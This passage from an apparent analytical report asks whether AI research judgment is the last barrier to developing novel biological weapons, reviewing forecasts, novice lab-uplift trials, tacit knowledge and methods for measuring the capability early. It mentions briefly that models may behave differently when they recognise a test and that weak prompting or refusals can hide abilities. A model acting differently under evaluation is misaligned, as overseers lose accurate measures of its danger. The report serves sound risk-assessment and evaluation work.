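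The training carried over better to a closer subject. On the pairs of AI research ideas that Wen and colleagues collected, the best version got 67.5 percent right without further training.

Neither study shows whether learning to judge AI research improves a model's predictions about laboratory biology. Uneven results on other tests suggest that any improvement would be partial. Claude Opus 5, for example, was good at predicting training runs but near chance on TASTE, the test of safety proposals. If taste were a single general ability, a model that did well on one test would usually do well on the other.

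One of the creators of TASTE distinguishes taste where results are easy to check from taste where they are not. Developers can train the first kind directly, but it is uncertain how much that improves the second. The researcher also doubts that gains on one hard-to-check research task carry over well to others, because models would probably be much stronger by now if they did. A large collection of such tasks could change this, since developers could then look for training methods that also improve scores on tasks left out of training.

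*Research is exploration* describes taste as rules of thumb that people learn from experiments they have run or read about, and that generalize only in part. This is a reason to expect taste to carry over only partly between fields. A chemist who moves into batteries already knows to repeat a surprising measurement, but still has to learn which surprises usually come from a cracked pellet.

### How forecasters use research taste

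Kokotajlo and Lifland treat taste as a multiplier on the value of experiments. If a model selects experiments that are N times as valuable, research goes N times as fast even if nothing else changes. This is their reply to people who use Amdahl's law to argue that slow steps will hold AI research back.

To estimate how much taste varies, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, with a factor of 3.25 from taste alone. Their forecast relies heavily on this very small, informal survey. They estimate that AI systems as good as the best human researchers, but faster and more numerous, would make algorithms improve 25 times as fast. They assume that a system better by two more steps of 3.25 would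 multiply that by about 10 (3.25²), to about 250 times.

The forecast also depends on when AI develops research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would probably take people about four years without AI, but about four months with the coder's help. They gave a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be as good as the best researchers, or very close, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. Two contributors to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading AI company.

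The successor to these forecasts, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), makes automating taste a separate stage between automating coding and a possible intelligence explosion. It asks whether improvements in taste alone could make AI research accelerate indefinitely. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research in time T, and each later doubling takes b times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

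total time = T(1 − bⁿ)/(1 − b)

AI 2027 used a b of about 0.7, so ten doublings take 3.2 times as long as the first. In the newer model's median case, b is 1.2 and ten doublings take 26 times as long as the first, although b was below 1 in 38 percent of simulations. Most of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at taste. Jaffe and Sherburn's more recent TasteVal trend would make the newer model's dates earlier again.

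### What if each experiment takes weeks?

Better taste saves more time where experiments are slow. Suppose the battery group must run 40 three-week tests in a row, which takes 120 weeks. A researcher whose choices are 3.25 times as good would need about 12 tests, or 37 weeks. The same improvement would cut 40 one-hour computer experiments to about 12 hours, which saves little more than a day.

Slow experiments make taste harder to acquire. Mule and colleagues trained their model on about 10,600 comparisons. A laboratory that produced ten new comparisons a week would need about 20 years to collect that many. A developer could start with published results, but those would help least with experiments unlike any done before.

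Forecasts for AI research therefore should not be read as forecasts for biology. Kokotajlo and Lifland did expect a system that was extremely good at AI research to carry many of its skills over to other fields. Transfer tests so far only modestly support this, but they used models far weaker than those in the forecast.

### Will taste come late or soon?

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that AI will automate research judgment late. AI automates a task sooner, on this account, when the output is easy to check, the task is well specified, feedback is quick, training data is plentiful, and the work draws on few fields. Choosing research directions does poorly on these criteria. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over almost all well-specified technical work in alignment research within a year, but not much of the judgment within 18 months.

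Africa acknowledges that the evidence about judgment is mostly an absence of claims that AI can exercise it. The essay also raises the possibility that taste is only reasoning combined with a search through many options. If so, a computer could work through what people experience as intuition, and models might acquire taste suddenly as their reasoning improved.

Anthropic leans toward expecting AI to develop research judgment soon, because every ability it can measure has kept improving, including ones that are hard to define, such as writing good code. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks from Anthropic's staff rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. But Anthropic also says more computing power and data might not produce the judgment of a great researcher, as opposed to a competent one, in which case developers might need a new kind of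 model.

*Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* concludes that researchers' taste is no longer better than AI's, based on Anthropic's comparison of their next steps. The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher went off course.

The two sides are partly talking about different abilities. Models have caught up with experts at choosing experiments in TasteVal but still lag at choosing research questions, which is closer to what Africa had in mind. Developing a novel weapon falls between the two, because the goal is clear but results come slowly, relevant data are scarce and the work spans several fields. Models will therefore probably develop good judgment about weapons development later than about AI experiments, but perhaps sooner than they learn to choose important research questions. Accurate simulations or automated laboratories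 would shorten the delay by providing faster feedback.

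## Is judgment the last barrier?

Judgment is most plausibly the last barrier to dangerous research for a well-funded team that wants to develop a novel weapon and has competent scientists but no world-class specialist. Such a team can buy equipment and hire people with laboratory experience, and current models can give it the literature and do much of the data analysis. But it can't easily hire someone with the judgment to tell which ideas would work, because perhaps only a few hundred people have it and few of them would agree to help.

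Practical ability is more common. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials that harmful biological work requires. If both figures are roughly right, practical ability is about a hundred times as common as specialist judgment. The comparison is loose, because the two estimates come from different sources and count different things.

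Judgment supplied by a model would also spread faster than anything else the team lacks, because the model could advise many teams at once, while each team would still have to find its own equipment and staff. A human specialist has time to advise only a few teams and can refuse to help.

This view faces four main objections. Other barriers might stop a team that had excellent judgment. Many teams may already have good judgment of their own. Enough trial and error might make up for a lack of it. And a catastrophe might not require anything new.

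### Skills, materials and organization

Much of what a good laboratory worker knows is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words. An experienced battery researcher may feel that a pellet is about to crack, but can't capture that feeling in written instructions. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, explains that people learn such skills from hands-on mentorship and that a model can't acquire them by reading the whole internet.

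Peppin and colleagues argue that getting information is only an early step toward a biological attack. Every later step needs materials, facilities and practical skill. In 2025 they knew of no study that had tested whether better information from AI leads to success at any of those later steps, and they urged researchers to analyze the whole chain of steps.

Past weapons programs struggled for similar reasons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied their history, argues that they rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent. Living organisms behave unpredictably and are sensitive to handling, so the programs depended on specialized knowledge. She considers lack of access to that knowledge the greatest barrier to making such weapons. Organization mattered too, because scientists build this knowledge by sharing their failures with colleagues, and a secret program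 has to limit what its staff can share.

This history gives the thesis only partial support. The specialized knowledge that the programs lacked included both hands-on skill and good judgment, and it is hard to tell from the historical record which was scarcer. AI could also weaken the organizational barrier without having any research taste. A team with a capable model needs fewer people, which makes its work easier to coordinate and its secret easier to keep.

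Tacit knowledge may also be less of a barrier than it used to be. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has already eroded parts of it. A video, for example, can show a movement that a written procedure can't describe.

### What happened when novices tried laboratory work

By early 2025, models were beating experts on written tests of laboratory problems. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use that knowledge to succeed in the laboratory.

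The largest public trial of this question took place that summer. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions.

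The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five laboratory tasks, three of which formed the core of the trial. They knew the goal of each task but had no instructions or teacher, and they had to choose their own materials from a long list. They could try as often as they liked. The people judging the results did not know which participants had used a model.

Only four participants with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks, so the trial provides little evidence about which group was better at the whole sequence. On one core task, 69 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, and those with models succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance.

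The models seem to have helped people get started. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, they found that each of 21 steps was completed by more people with models than without. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

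Over the eight weeks, participants without a model became more convinced that one would have helped them, while participants with a model became less convinced that theirs helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that video conveys some tacit knowledge.

An earlier pilot study with ten employees of a US national laboratory was also inconclusive. Like the larger trial, it involved people with no training in laboratory work, so neither study shows how much a model would help a team that hired trained staff.

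Novices gain much more from AI when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested this with eight sets of biology problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, and 47 with technical backgrounds did the tasks that required programming. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

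*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) partly tests whether novices can relay a model's answers. Novices with models did worse than the models did alone, so the novices, if anything, made the results worse. Someone working in a lab can't hand the task to a model in the same way.

### Was it their hands or the advice?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, that a lack of hands-on skill only partly explains why the novices in the laboratory trial failed, though the contrast between computer and bench suggests it as the cause. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organization, they read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

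They focused on one core task, which began with choosing materials and a method. Participants could make this choice entirely on a computer, so models should have been able to help with it. Of the 77 participants with access to models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 participants went on to complete the task, which seemed to show that most chose correctly and then failed at the lab work.

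But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination in their final attempt, and another four had the right materials but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41 percent instead of 21 percent.

If all 60 participants had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who had one, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, bad advice from the models seems to have stopped many participants who might otherwise have succeeded.

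Most of these were factual mistakes, because careful analysis would have found the right choice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models avoid several of them and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift. But a model could avoid all these mistakes and still lack taste in choosing a research direction.

The participants' response to failure is more relevant to research taste. They had unlimited attempts, yet 27 people were still using the wrong materials when they gave up or ran out of time, because they had not worked out that the plan was at fault. In the battery laboratory, this would be like pressing each new pellet more carefully when the material could never conduct well. Knowing when to stop practicing and question the plan is tactical taste, and beginners needed it even for a task that experts consider routine.

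### How much protection does inexperience give?

Some biologists think that policymakers rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio to argue that relying on inexperience is a weak security strategy. They estimate that people can learn many of the relevant skills in days and become competent within a few weeks (quoted in Turner 2026, *October 2026 links*). They do not claim that everyone who learns basic skills could develop a weapon.

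The trial's results partly support that estimate. Over 39 sessions totaling 156 hours, or about four full working weeks, most participants completed one of the core tasks without a teacher, though very few completed all three. Each skill may be quick to learn, but combining them into a long project is much harder because one weak step can ruin the whole sequence.

A shortage of practical skill protects mainly against novices. A team with millions of dollars can hire people with laboratory experience, and Anthropic's current definition of CB-2 assumes that the team has hired them. Materials, facilities and the need for secrecy would still be obstacles for this team, but neither the trials with novices nor the ratings of models measure how large those obstacles are.

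Forecasters expect these other obstacles to matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they said they would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future version of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. If novices' laboratory skill were the only obstacle, the likelihood should rise closer to fivefold.

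The forecast shows why even a large gain at one step may produce a much smaller change in the overall danger. But it is an opinion about a hypothetical result, and it does not identify which obstacles remain. A better model would also not affect every cause of such outbreaks equally.

### Teams with judgment of their own

The thesis is weaker for a team that already has a specialist to decide what to try. Even a model with poor taste could let that specialist guide more projects. Suppose the battery group's leading scientist spends 40 hours a week on a project, with 10 spent choosing and interpreting experiments and 30 spent on reading, analysis and writing. If a model takes over those 30 hours and the scientist needs 6 hours to check its work, the project takes 16 hours a week. The scientist could then guide two and a half such projects in the time that one used to take, even though the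 model has added no judgment of its own.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that models can also help experts who move into a neighboring field. These experts already know how to plan experiments and recognize a suspicious result. They mainly lack the new field's facts and methods, which a model with a good command of the literature can supply even if its research taste is poor.

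Anthropic no longer rules out that its models could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. In September it said tests had clearly shown that its 2025 models were far from able to do this, but that for current models "the evidence is no longer certain".

In a planning exercise that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet. Reviewers judged that even the best plans were not fully viable. The exercise shows that models can improve an expert's plan on paper, but the improvement could come from better knowledge as much as from better ideas.

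No published trial appears to measure how much AI helps experienced scientists at the laboratory bench. This is a serious gap, because experts are closer to being able to do dangerous work, so less help could be enough to matter. Such a trial would be harder to run than one with students because experts' time is expensive, their abilities vary widely, and the task must be harmless but hard enough that a specialist might fail without help.

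Without such trials, researchers can only reason from which parts of the work AI speeds up. If laboratory tests take most of the time, Amdahl's law implies that faster reading and analysis will shorten an expert's project only modestly. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that scientists use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

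Few specialists have good judgment about every part of a large project. A chemist may have excellent taste in battery materials but little sense of which factory processes will work. Developing a novel weapon also spans several fields, so even a strong team could have gaps that a model with poor judgment can't fill. Research taste may therefore still be the bottleneck in some parts of an expert team's work.

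### Who asks for help

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides a little evidence about who wants AI's help with worrying biology. It describes five cases in which people used Anthropic's models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. These people were working scientists, some with state support. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

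It also searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes.

Some of the scientists evidently wanted judgment from the models as well as clerical help, even though their training had given them some judgment of their own. One spent weeks using two of Anthropic's weaker models for tasks that included interpreting results and deciding which experiments to prioritize. Anthropic thought the help these models gave was limited and mostly clerical. Another user had the newer Opus 5 draft a complete grant application, including its central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour.

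The scientists might not know what their work is for. Anthropic compares this with Biopreparat, a Soviet program that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Such secrecy also wastes the scientists' judgment, because if they don't know the real goal, they can't point out that an experiment won't serve it.

These cases make it unsafe to assume that the people of most concern are novices. They do not show how often experts seek such help compared with novices, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and can see only what happens on its own services.

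### When trial and error can replace judgment

A team with poor judgment can still succeed if it can test enough ideas. The record search for elliptic curves worked despite its tiny success rate because each check took so little computation.

Suppose that each candidate works with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in N tests is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

To have a 95 percent chance of finding a candidate that works, a group must test about 3/p candidates, where p is the fraction that work. If one in 100,000 works, the group must test about 300,000. A computer that checks a thousand candidates a second would finish in five minutes. A battery laboratory that tests five materials a week would need more than 1,100 years.

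Judgment can close most of that gap. If better triage raised the success rate to one in a hundred, the laboratory would need about 300 tests, which would take a little over a year. The same improvement would save the computer less than five minutes. This is why a lack of taste has held models back so little on problems where answers can be checked quickly and automatically.

Trial and error also needs reliable tests. A program that checks a formal proof should essentially never accept a wrong one, but laboratory tests give false positives. Among 300,000 materials, about three would work. If a test wrongly approves 5 percent of the rest, the group will also have about 15,000 false leads.

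Repeating the test can remove most of these false leads if its errors are random. A second round would leave about 750, a third about 38 and a fourth about two. Together, the three extra rounds would add only about 16,000 tests, or 5 percent.

But some errors happen for the same reason every time. A material might perform well in every coin-sized battery and fail in every car, so testing more small batteries would never expose the problem. Somebody has to suspect that the test is misleading and design another one. That takes research taste, so even a very large testing budget does not remove the need for it. Zitnik and colleagues similarly describe laboratory and clinical feedback as sparse, delayed and noisy, and say that AI systems will have to learn from it over long periods.

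Software falls between mathematics and biology. A programmer can run a test in seconds and repeat it thousands of times, but passing every test does not prove that a program will behave well with real users. Trial and error still works very well for narrow goals, such as making a program faster or finding a flaw in it. An attacker who finds a flaw can often confirm it almost immediately. The recent cryptography findings show that AI can already help produce dangerous knowledge in a nearby field.

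Accurate simulations and laboratory robots could make some areas of biology more like software. But a group would have to choose a simulation that predicts the result it cares about, and may need many slow experiments to check those predictions. A simulation that is wrong about unusual materials would be least helpful to a group looking for something new.

A wealthy government could afford far more tests than a small team. But a program that relies on running many tests needs more staff, materials and space, which makes it harder to manage and to hide. Good judgment would therefore be most valuable to a group that is small or has to remain secret, because such a group has little room for mistakes.

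### Dangers that already exist

The most basic objection is that someone can cause a catastrophe without a new idea. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills. Known dangers fall under Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, and people who reproduce them can follow earlier work. A model's poor research taste is therefore little reassurance about these dangers. The accuracy of its practical advice matters much more, and the reanalysis of the novice trial suggests that this is improving.

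Defenders of the thesis can reply that novel dangers deserve separate attention because nobody has prepared for them. Governments and doctors can stockpile treatments and develop tests for a known danger, but with a new one they might first have to work out what it is. The worst outcomes could therefore require a new danger, even if many terrible ones do not.

They can also reply that known work still takes judgment. The novices who never questioned their choice of materials, for example, were attempting something others had done many times. But a model doesn't need great taste to help with such failures. It may only need to know the usual causes and suggest checking them in a sensible order, which takes knowledge more than originality.

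Both replies leave most of the objection unanswered. Judgment may be the main barrier to novel weapons, but a developer that watches only for better research taste could miss a large increase in danger from models that have become more accurate and easier for beginners to use.

### Where judgment is the limiting step

The table shows which steps are most likely to limit different groups that want to develop a new danger, and how much a model with excellent research judgment would change for each group.

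| Group | Likely limiting steps | Effect of a model with excellent judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A novice working alone | Practical skill, materials and facilities | Small until those obstacles are gone |
| A well-funded team without a specialist | Judgment | Large, because it supplies what the team can't hire |
| A team with a specialist | The specialist's time, gaps in expertise and slow tests | Moderate, mostly through fewer wasted tests |
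| A large state program | Organization, secrecy and slow tests | Moderate, and larger if it lets the program stay small |

The evidence is weakest for capable teams without a specialist, the case that matters most to the thesis. The laboratory trials involved novices, and the exercises with trained scientists produced only written plans. Nobody has shown that poor judgment would stop a capable team with money, staff and a current model. The claim that it would is an inference from the model's weak ideas, the small number of specialists and the history of programs that had money but lacked knowledge.

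Money might also buy less than the thesis assumes. If well-funded teams often fail to organize their scientists or obtain what they need, better judgment from a model would help them only after they had solved those problems. Past programs give some reason to expect such failures. But a model with good judgment could warn a team early that a plan was impractical, so better judgment might make some of the other barriers easier to overcome.

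The answer also depends on the field. Judgment limits progress less in mathematics and software when the goal is clear and a computer can check the answer, because a model can make up for bad guesses with more attempts. It limits progress much more in biology and chemistry, where each bad guess can waste weeks. Faster and more reliable tests would make judgment less of a limit there, so a team could become more capable even if the models' research taste did not improve.

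## How could this capability be measured before it arrives?

If poor judgment is what stops some teams from developing a novel weapon, AI developers need to notice improvements in their models' judgment early enough to prepare safeguards. The biology tests of 2025 were of little use for this. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research organization Epoch AI, reviewed the tests of eight developers. The most common type was the benchmark, a set of questions that a computer can grade. Benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biology tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's, and models were already beating experts on most of them.

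A low score on these benchmarks would have been reassuring, but a high score was hard to interpret because real projects are much messier than exam questions. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could help amateurs make weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to add protections to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

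Part of this critique is now out of date. Researchers have since studied novices using AI models in real laboratories, and developers have started to test models' ideas and predictions. But high scores are still hard to interpret. To give early warning about research judgment, a test needs harmless tasks that require the same skill as dangerous ones, answers the model has never seen, and specialists for comparison. It also needs a serious effort to get the model's best work, enough cases to rule out luck, and an alarm threshold set in advance.

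### Harmless tasks that need the same skill

Developers cannot ethically test whether a model could complete a weapons project, so they use harmless proxy tasks, such as inventing prediction methods in EUREKA-Bench or running experiments in Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory.

A proxy test isn't useful if it leaves out the hard part of the real task. Ho and Berg describe a test in which models look for errors inserted into published laboratory instructions, but anyone doing the real work could read the correct version. TasteVal has a less obvious gap, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and so left out research where feedback is slow.

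A closer proxy for research taste would give the model slow and sometimes misleading feedback. For example, evaluators could take a finished but unpublished battery project with 1,000 candidate materials and let a model request the results of only 30 tests. The cheapest test, in coin-sized cells, would give the wrong answer for one family of materials. A model with good judgment would use some of its 30 requests to check those results with a better test.

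### Keeping the answers out of training data

If a model has already read the answer, a test of its judgment may only measure its memory. The simplest solution is to use unpublished results, as OpenAI did for Bio-Probe, the forecasting test that Turner describes. But such results are scarce, and they stop being useful once researchers publish them and new models train on the papers.

Evaluators can also choose a cutoff date and ask models to predict the research that came after it, as Zhong and colleagues did with papers from 2026. Only two of their six models had finished training before 2026, so the other four may have been trained on those papers. Those four predicted fewer of the papers than the older two did, so any leak gave them no obvious advantage, but this is only mildly reassuring because the models differed in many other ways.

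Kanke reduced this risk by testing models on recent papers. The study's seven papers appeared between August 3 and September 24, 2026, and the models proposed follow-up experiments between October 6 and 8, so hardly anyone had had time to publish a follow-up that a model could copy. A test like this becomes outdated within months, so somebody has to keep renewing it.

Other researchers disguise the answers or invent new ones. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrote landmark discoveries as puzzles without their usual technical terms, though a model that knows the discovery might still recognize it. ARIA, a British research funding agency, took a more thorough approach in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). It built five simulated worlds, each with about five scientific rules unlike those on Earth. AI agents had to discover the rules by running experiments with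 simulated instruments.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither found more than three. ARIA counted only the best of three runs and did not penalize wrong rules, so the scores may overstate the models' ability. Because nobody has experience in an invented world, the test also leaves out a large part of real research taste, which is knowing from experience what usually works in a field.

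### Could a model from 1911 discover relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a far more ambitious test using frozen literature. He would train an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

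Researchers have begun to train models on old text, but these models are still weak. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on English texts from 1700 to 1913. It correctly answered 28 percent of a set of difficult school science questions, where guessing would get about 25 percent. Qwen3-4B, a modern model about half its size, got 52 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because some of the questions assume modern knowledge, but a model this weak would not derive general relativity.

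Old text is scarce and often badly transcribed. TypewriterLM's training data contained 54 billion tokens, far fewer than modern models are trained on. Almost 98 percent came from one collection of scanned library books, and only 0.13 percent from the Royal Society's scientific papers. All of it was in English, although Einstein and many of the physicists whose work he built on published in German.

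*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports similar problems with a larger model trained on text from before 1931. With the same amount of computing, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Modern AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts.

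Later knowledge also leaks in through wrong dates, library records and modern introductions to old books. An early version of talkie knew that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and the larger version knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany after World War II. One way to look for leaks is to measure how much a description of an event surprises the model. If the model gives a text of B bytes a probability of P, then

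surprise = −log₂(P) / B

If a model assigns a 100-byte sentence a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁰, the sentence has a surprise of 1.2 bits per byte. Luo and colleagues measured surprise for 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. For models trained on old text, surprise was higher for events after their cutoffs, while for a modern model it stayed fairly level. This test can show that a model lacks most knowledge from after its cutoff, but it cannot rule out that the training text included one stray sentence about relativity.

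Even a perfect version of Hassabis's test would be a poor early warning. General relativity was an exceptional achievement, so a model could probably replace a weapons specialist long before it passed. The test also requires a specially trained model, so a pass would demonstrate the potential of a training method rather than the abilities of the developer's next product.

A more useful test would use many modest discoveries instead of a single great one. Levine and colleagues suggest checking whether their model can arrive at later inventions and papers, such as a 1935 helicopter patent. Evaluators could then watch the share of successes rise as the models improved.

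### Comparing models with real specialists

A score means little unless evaluators know how well a specialist would do on the same task. TasteVal has one of the best comparisons, based on 24 paid experts. Kanke's study had no human participants, but Kanke suggests giving people and models the same research budget in a future version.

Even established biology tests compare models with human experts incompletely. SecureBio often gives its human specialists only some of the questions that models answer. If those questions are easier or harder than the rest, the comparison will be misleading. Bio-Probe could add a human comparison with almost no extra work by having academics write down their predictions before running each experiment. Specialists from other laboratories could then predict the same results, which would show how much of the academics' success came from knowing their own project.

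### Getting a model's best work

A test can miss a dangerous ability if evaluators use poor prompts or tools. For example, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software, according to the AI company MindStudio. R&D World reports that the model scored 99.9 percent with software from OpenAI that preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

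The test's creators had also expected AI to keep needing more moves than humans, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra matched or beat people on this measure. A developer who had assumed that AI would keep exploring inefficiently would have been wrong, and one who had used only the standard software might have underestimated the size of the error.

Refusals can hide an ability too. OpenAI turned off its biology filters for the tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* so the assessors could examine the model more deeply. If the model itself still refuses some questions, leaving them out can distort its score, especially if they are the most dangerous ones. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra.

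Evaluators can check whether a test understates a model's ability by repeating it with better software or a larger budget. If the score jumps, they had not found the model's limit. An early-warning test should therefore report how scores change with effort, as MCNAIR recommended for Dyno's RNA problem.

### How many cases are enough?

A judge that guessed on the 92 pairs in TASTE would score 50 percent on average, with a standard error of about 5.2 percentage points. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 percent, which is about 1.9 standard errors above chance and just short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require for statistical significance. That was also the highest score among many models. If 20 models guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one scored 60 percent or more.

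Suppose evaluators want to distinguish a model that is truly right 60 percent of the time from one that guesses. They accept a 5 percent risk of mistaking a guesser's score for a real difference and want an 80 percent chance of noticing the better model. They need

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194

Evaluators need about 259 cases for a 90 percent chance of noticing the better model. With only 92, they would miss it about half the time.

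If OpenAI scored Bio-Probe's 21 forecasts simply as right or wrong, the standard error would be about 11 points. A model would need at least 16 right answers to rule out guessing, and a model with a true accuracy of 60 percent would reach 16 only about one time in ten. OpenAI asks for probabilities, which carry more information than yes-or-no answers, but not enough to make up for having so few forecasts.

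The real problem is worse because results from one laboratory tend to resemble each other. If each academic supplies m results with a correlation of r between them, the test is worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent cases. Bio-Probe has three results per academic on average. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce its 21 results to the equivalent of 13. At three results each, a test with 194 results would need about 65 academics, and more to allow for the correlation. That is a lot of recruiting, but it is within reach for a company that spends billions on training models.

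Adding more cases to a test does not help if the answer key is poor. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine learning proposals, enough to reduce the standard error to about 1.5 points. The proposals come from conference submissions, and the answer key is reviewers' ratings of their soundness. The test can measure agreement with reviewers precisely, but reviewers' opinions are a weak guide to which untested ideas will work.

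### Testing the ideas a model rejects

To judge whether a model chose well, evaluators also need to know what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Kanke's study made this comparison possible because AI agents attempted every proposed experiment. Each model had ranked its five experiments per paper and forecast their results before any of them ran.

In 38 percent of cases, the experiment a model ranked first was the one AI auditors later valued most, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. But picking the first idea the model wrote down, which was usually its most obvious, worked about as well. The models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 from always predicting the average success rate. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and a short description of each experiment, forecast about as well as the original.

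The models therefore had some ability to predict results, but designing the experiments and searching the literature gave them no measurable advantage. Testing only each model's top choice could not have shown this. Running every experiment takes more resources, though here each one took only minutes of computing. In a biology laboratory, evaluators could run just a random sample of the rejected ideas.

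The table compares the main tests of research taste.

| Test | What it measures | Ground truth | Human comparison | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-Probe | Predicting which hypotheses an experiment supports | Unpublished laboratory results | None described | Only 21 results |
| EUREKA-Bench | Inventing accurate new methods | Hidden data, plus grades for novelty | None described | Covers only work a computer can check |
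| TASTE | Choosing between proposals | Researchers' preferences | Estimated 77 percent agreement | Few pairs and no experimental results |
| SoundnessBench | Recognizing flawed proposals | Reviewers' ratings | Reviewers supply the answers | Depends on opinion |
| TasteVal | Choosing and interpreting experiments | Measured scores | 24 experts | Fast feedback, AI research only |
| IdeaTaste | Proposing research ideas | Later papers | Papers compared with one another | Rewards resemblance, not success |
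| rTaste | Proposing, ranking and forecasting experiments | Experimental results and AI auditors | None | AI judges decide what is valuable |
| ARIA's worlds | Discovering hidden rules | Rules built into a simulation | None described | Experience of real science does not help |

No test in the table combines biology, slow feedback, measured results and a comparison with specialists, which are the conditions that matter most for CB-2. Bio-Probe comes closest on measured results, and TasteVal comes closest on the comparison with specialists. Combining their methods would be more useful than adding another large collection of expert opinions.

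### Deciding beforehand what should cause alarm

Developers who set a threshold after seeing the results can always find a reason why the latest model falls short. A threshold set in advance can also be badly designed. Ho and Berg found that Anthropic's threshold for one trial with Claude Opus 4 was five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25 percent, so the threshold was apparently 125 percent. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell whether any model could reach the threshold.

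The choice of threshold can decide whether a result counts as a success, even when everyone agrees about the evidence. In Kanke's study, four proposals tested the same hypothesis about how a model's errors affect its output. Three set the threshold for success at a difference of 5 percentage points, and the fourth set it at 8. The first three succeeded and the fourth failed, but reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. A threshold should therefore be a known point at which discussion starts, and the full result should be reported with it.

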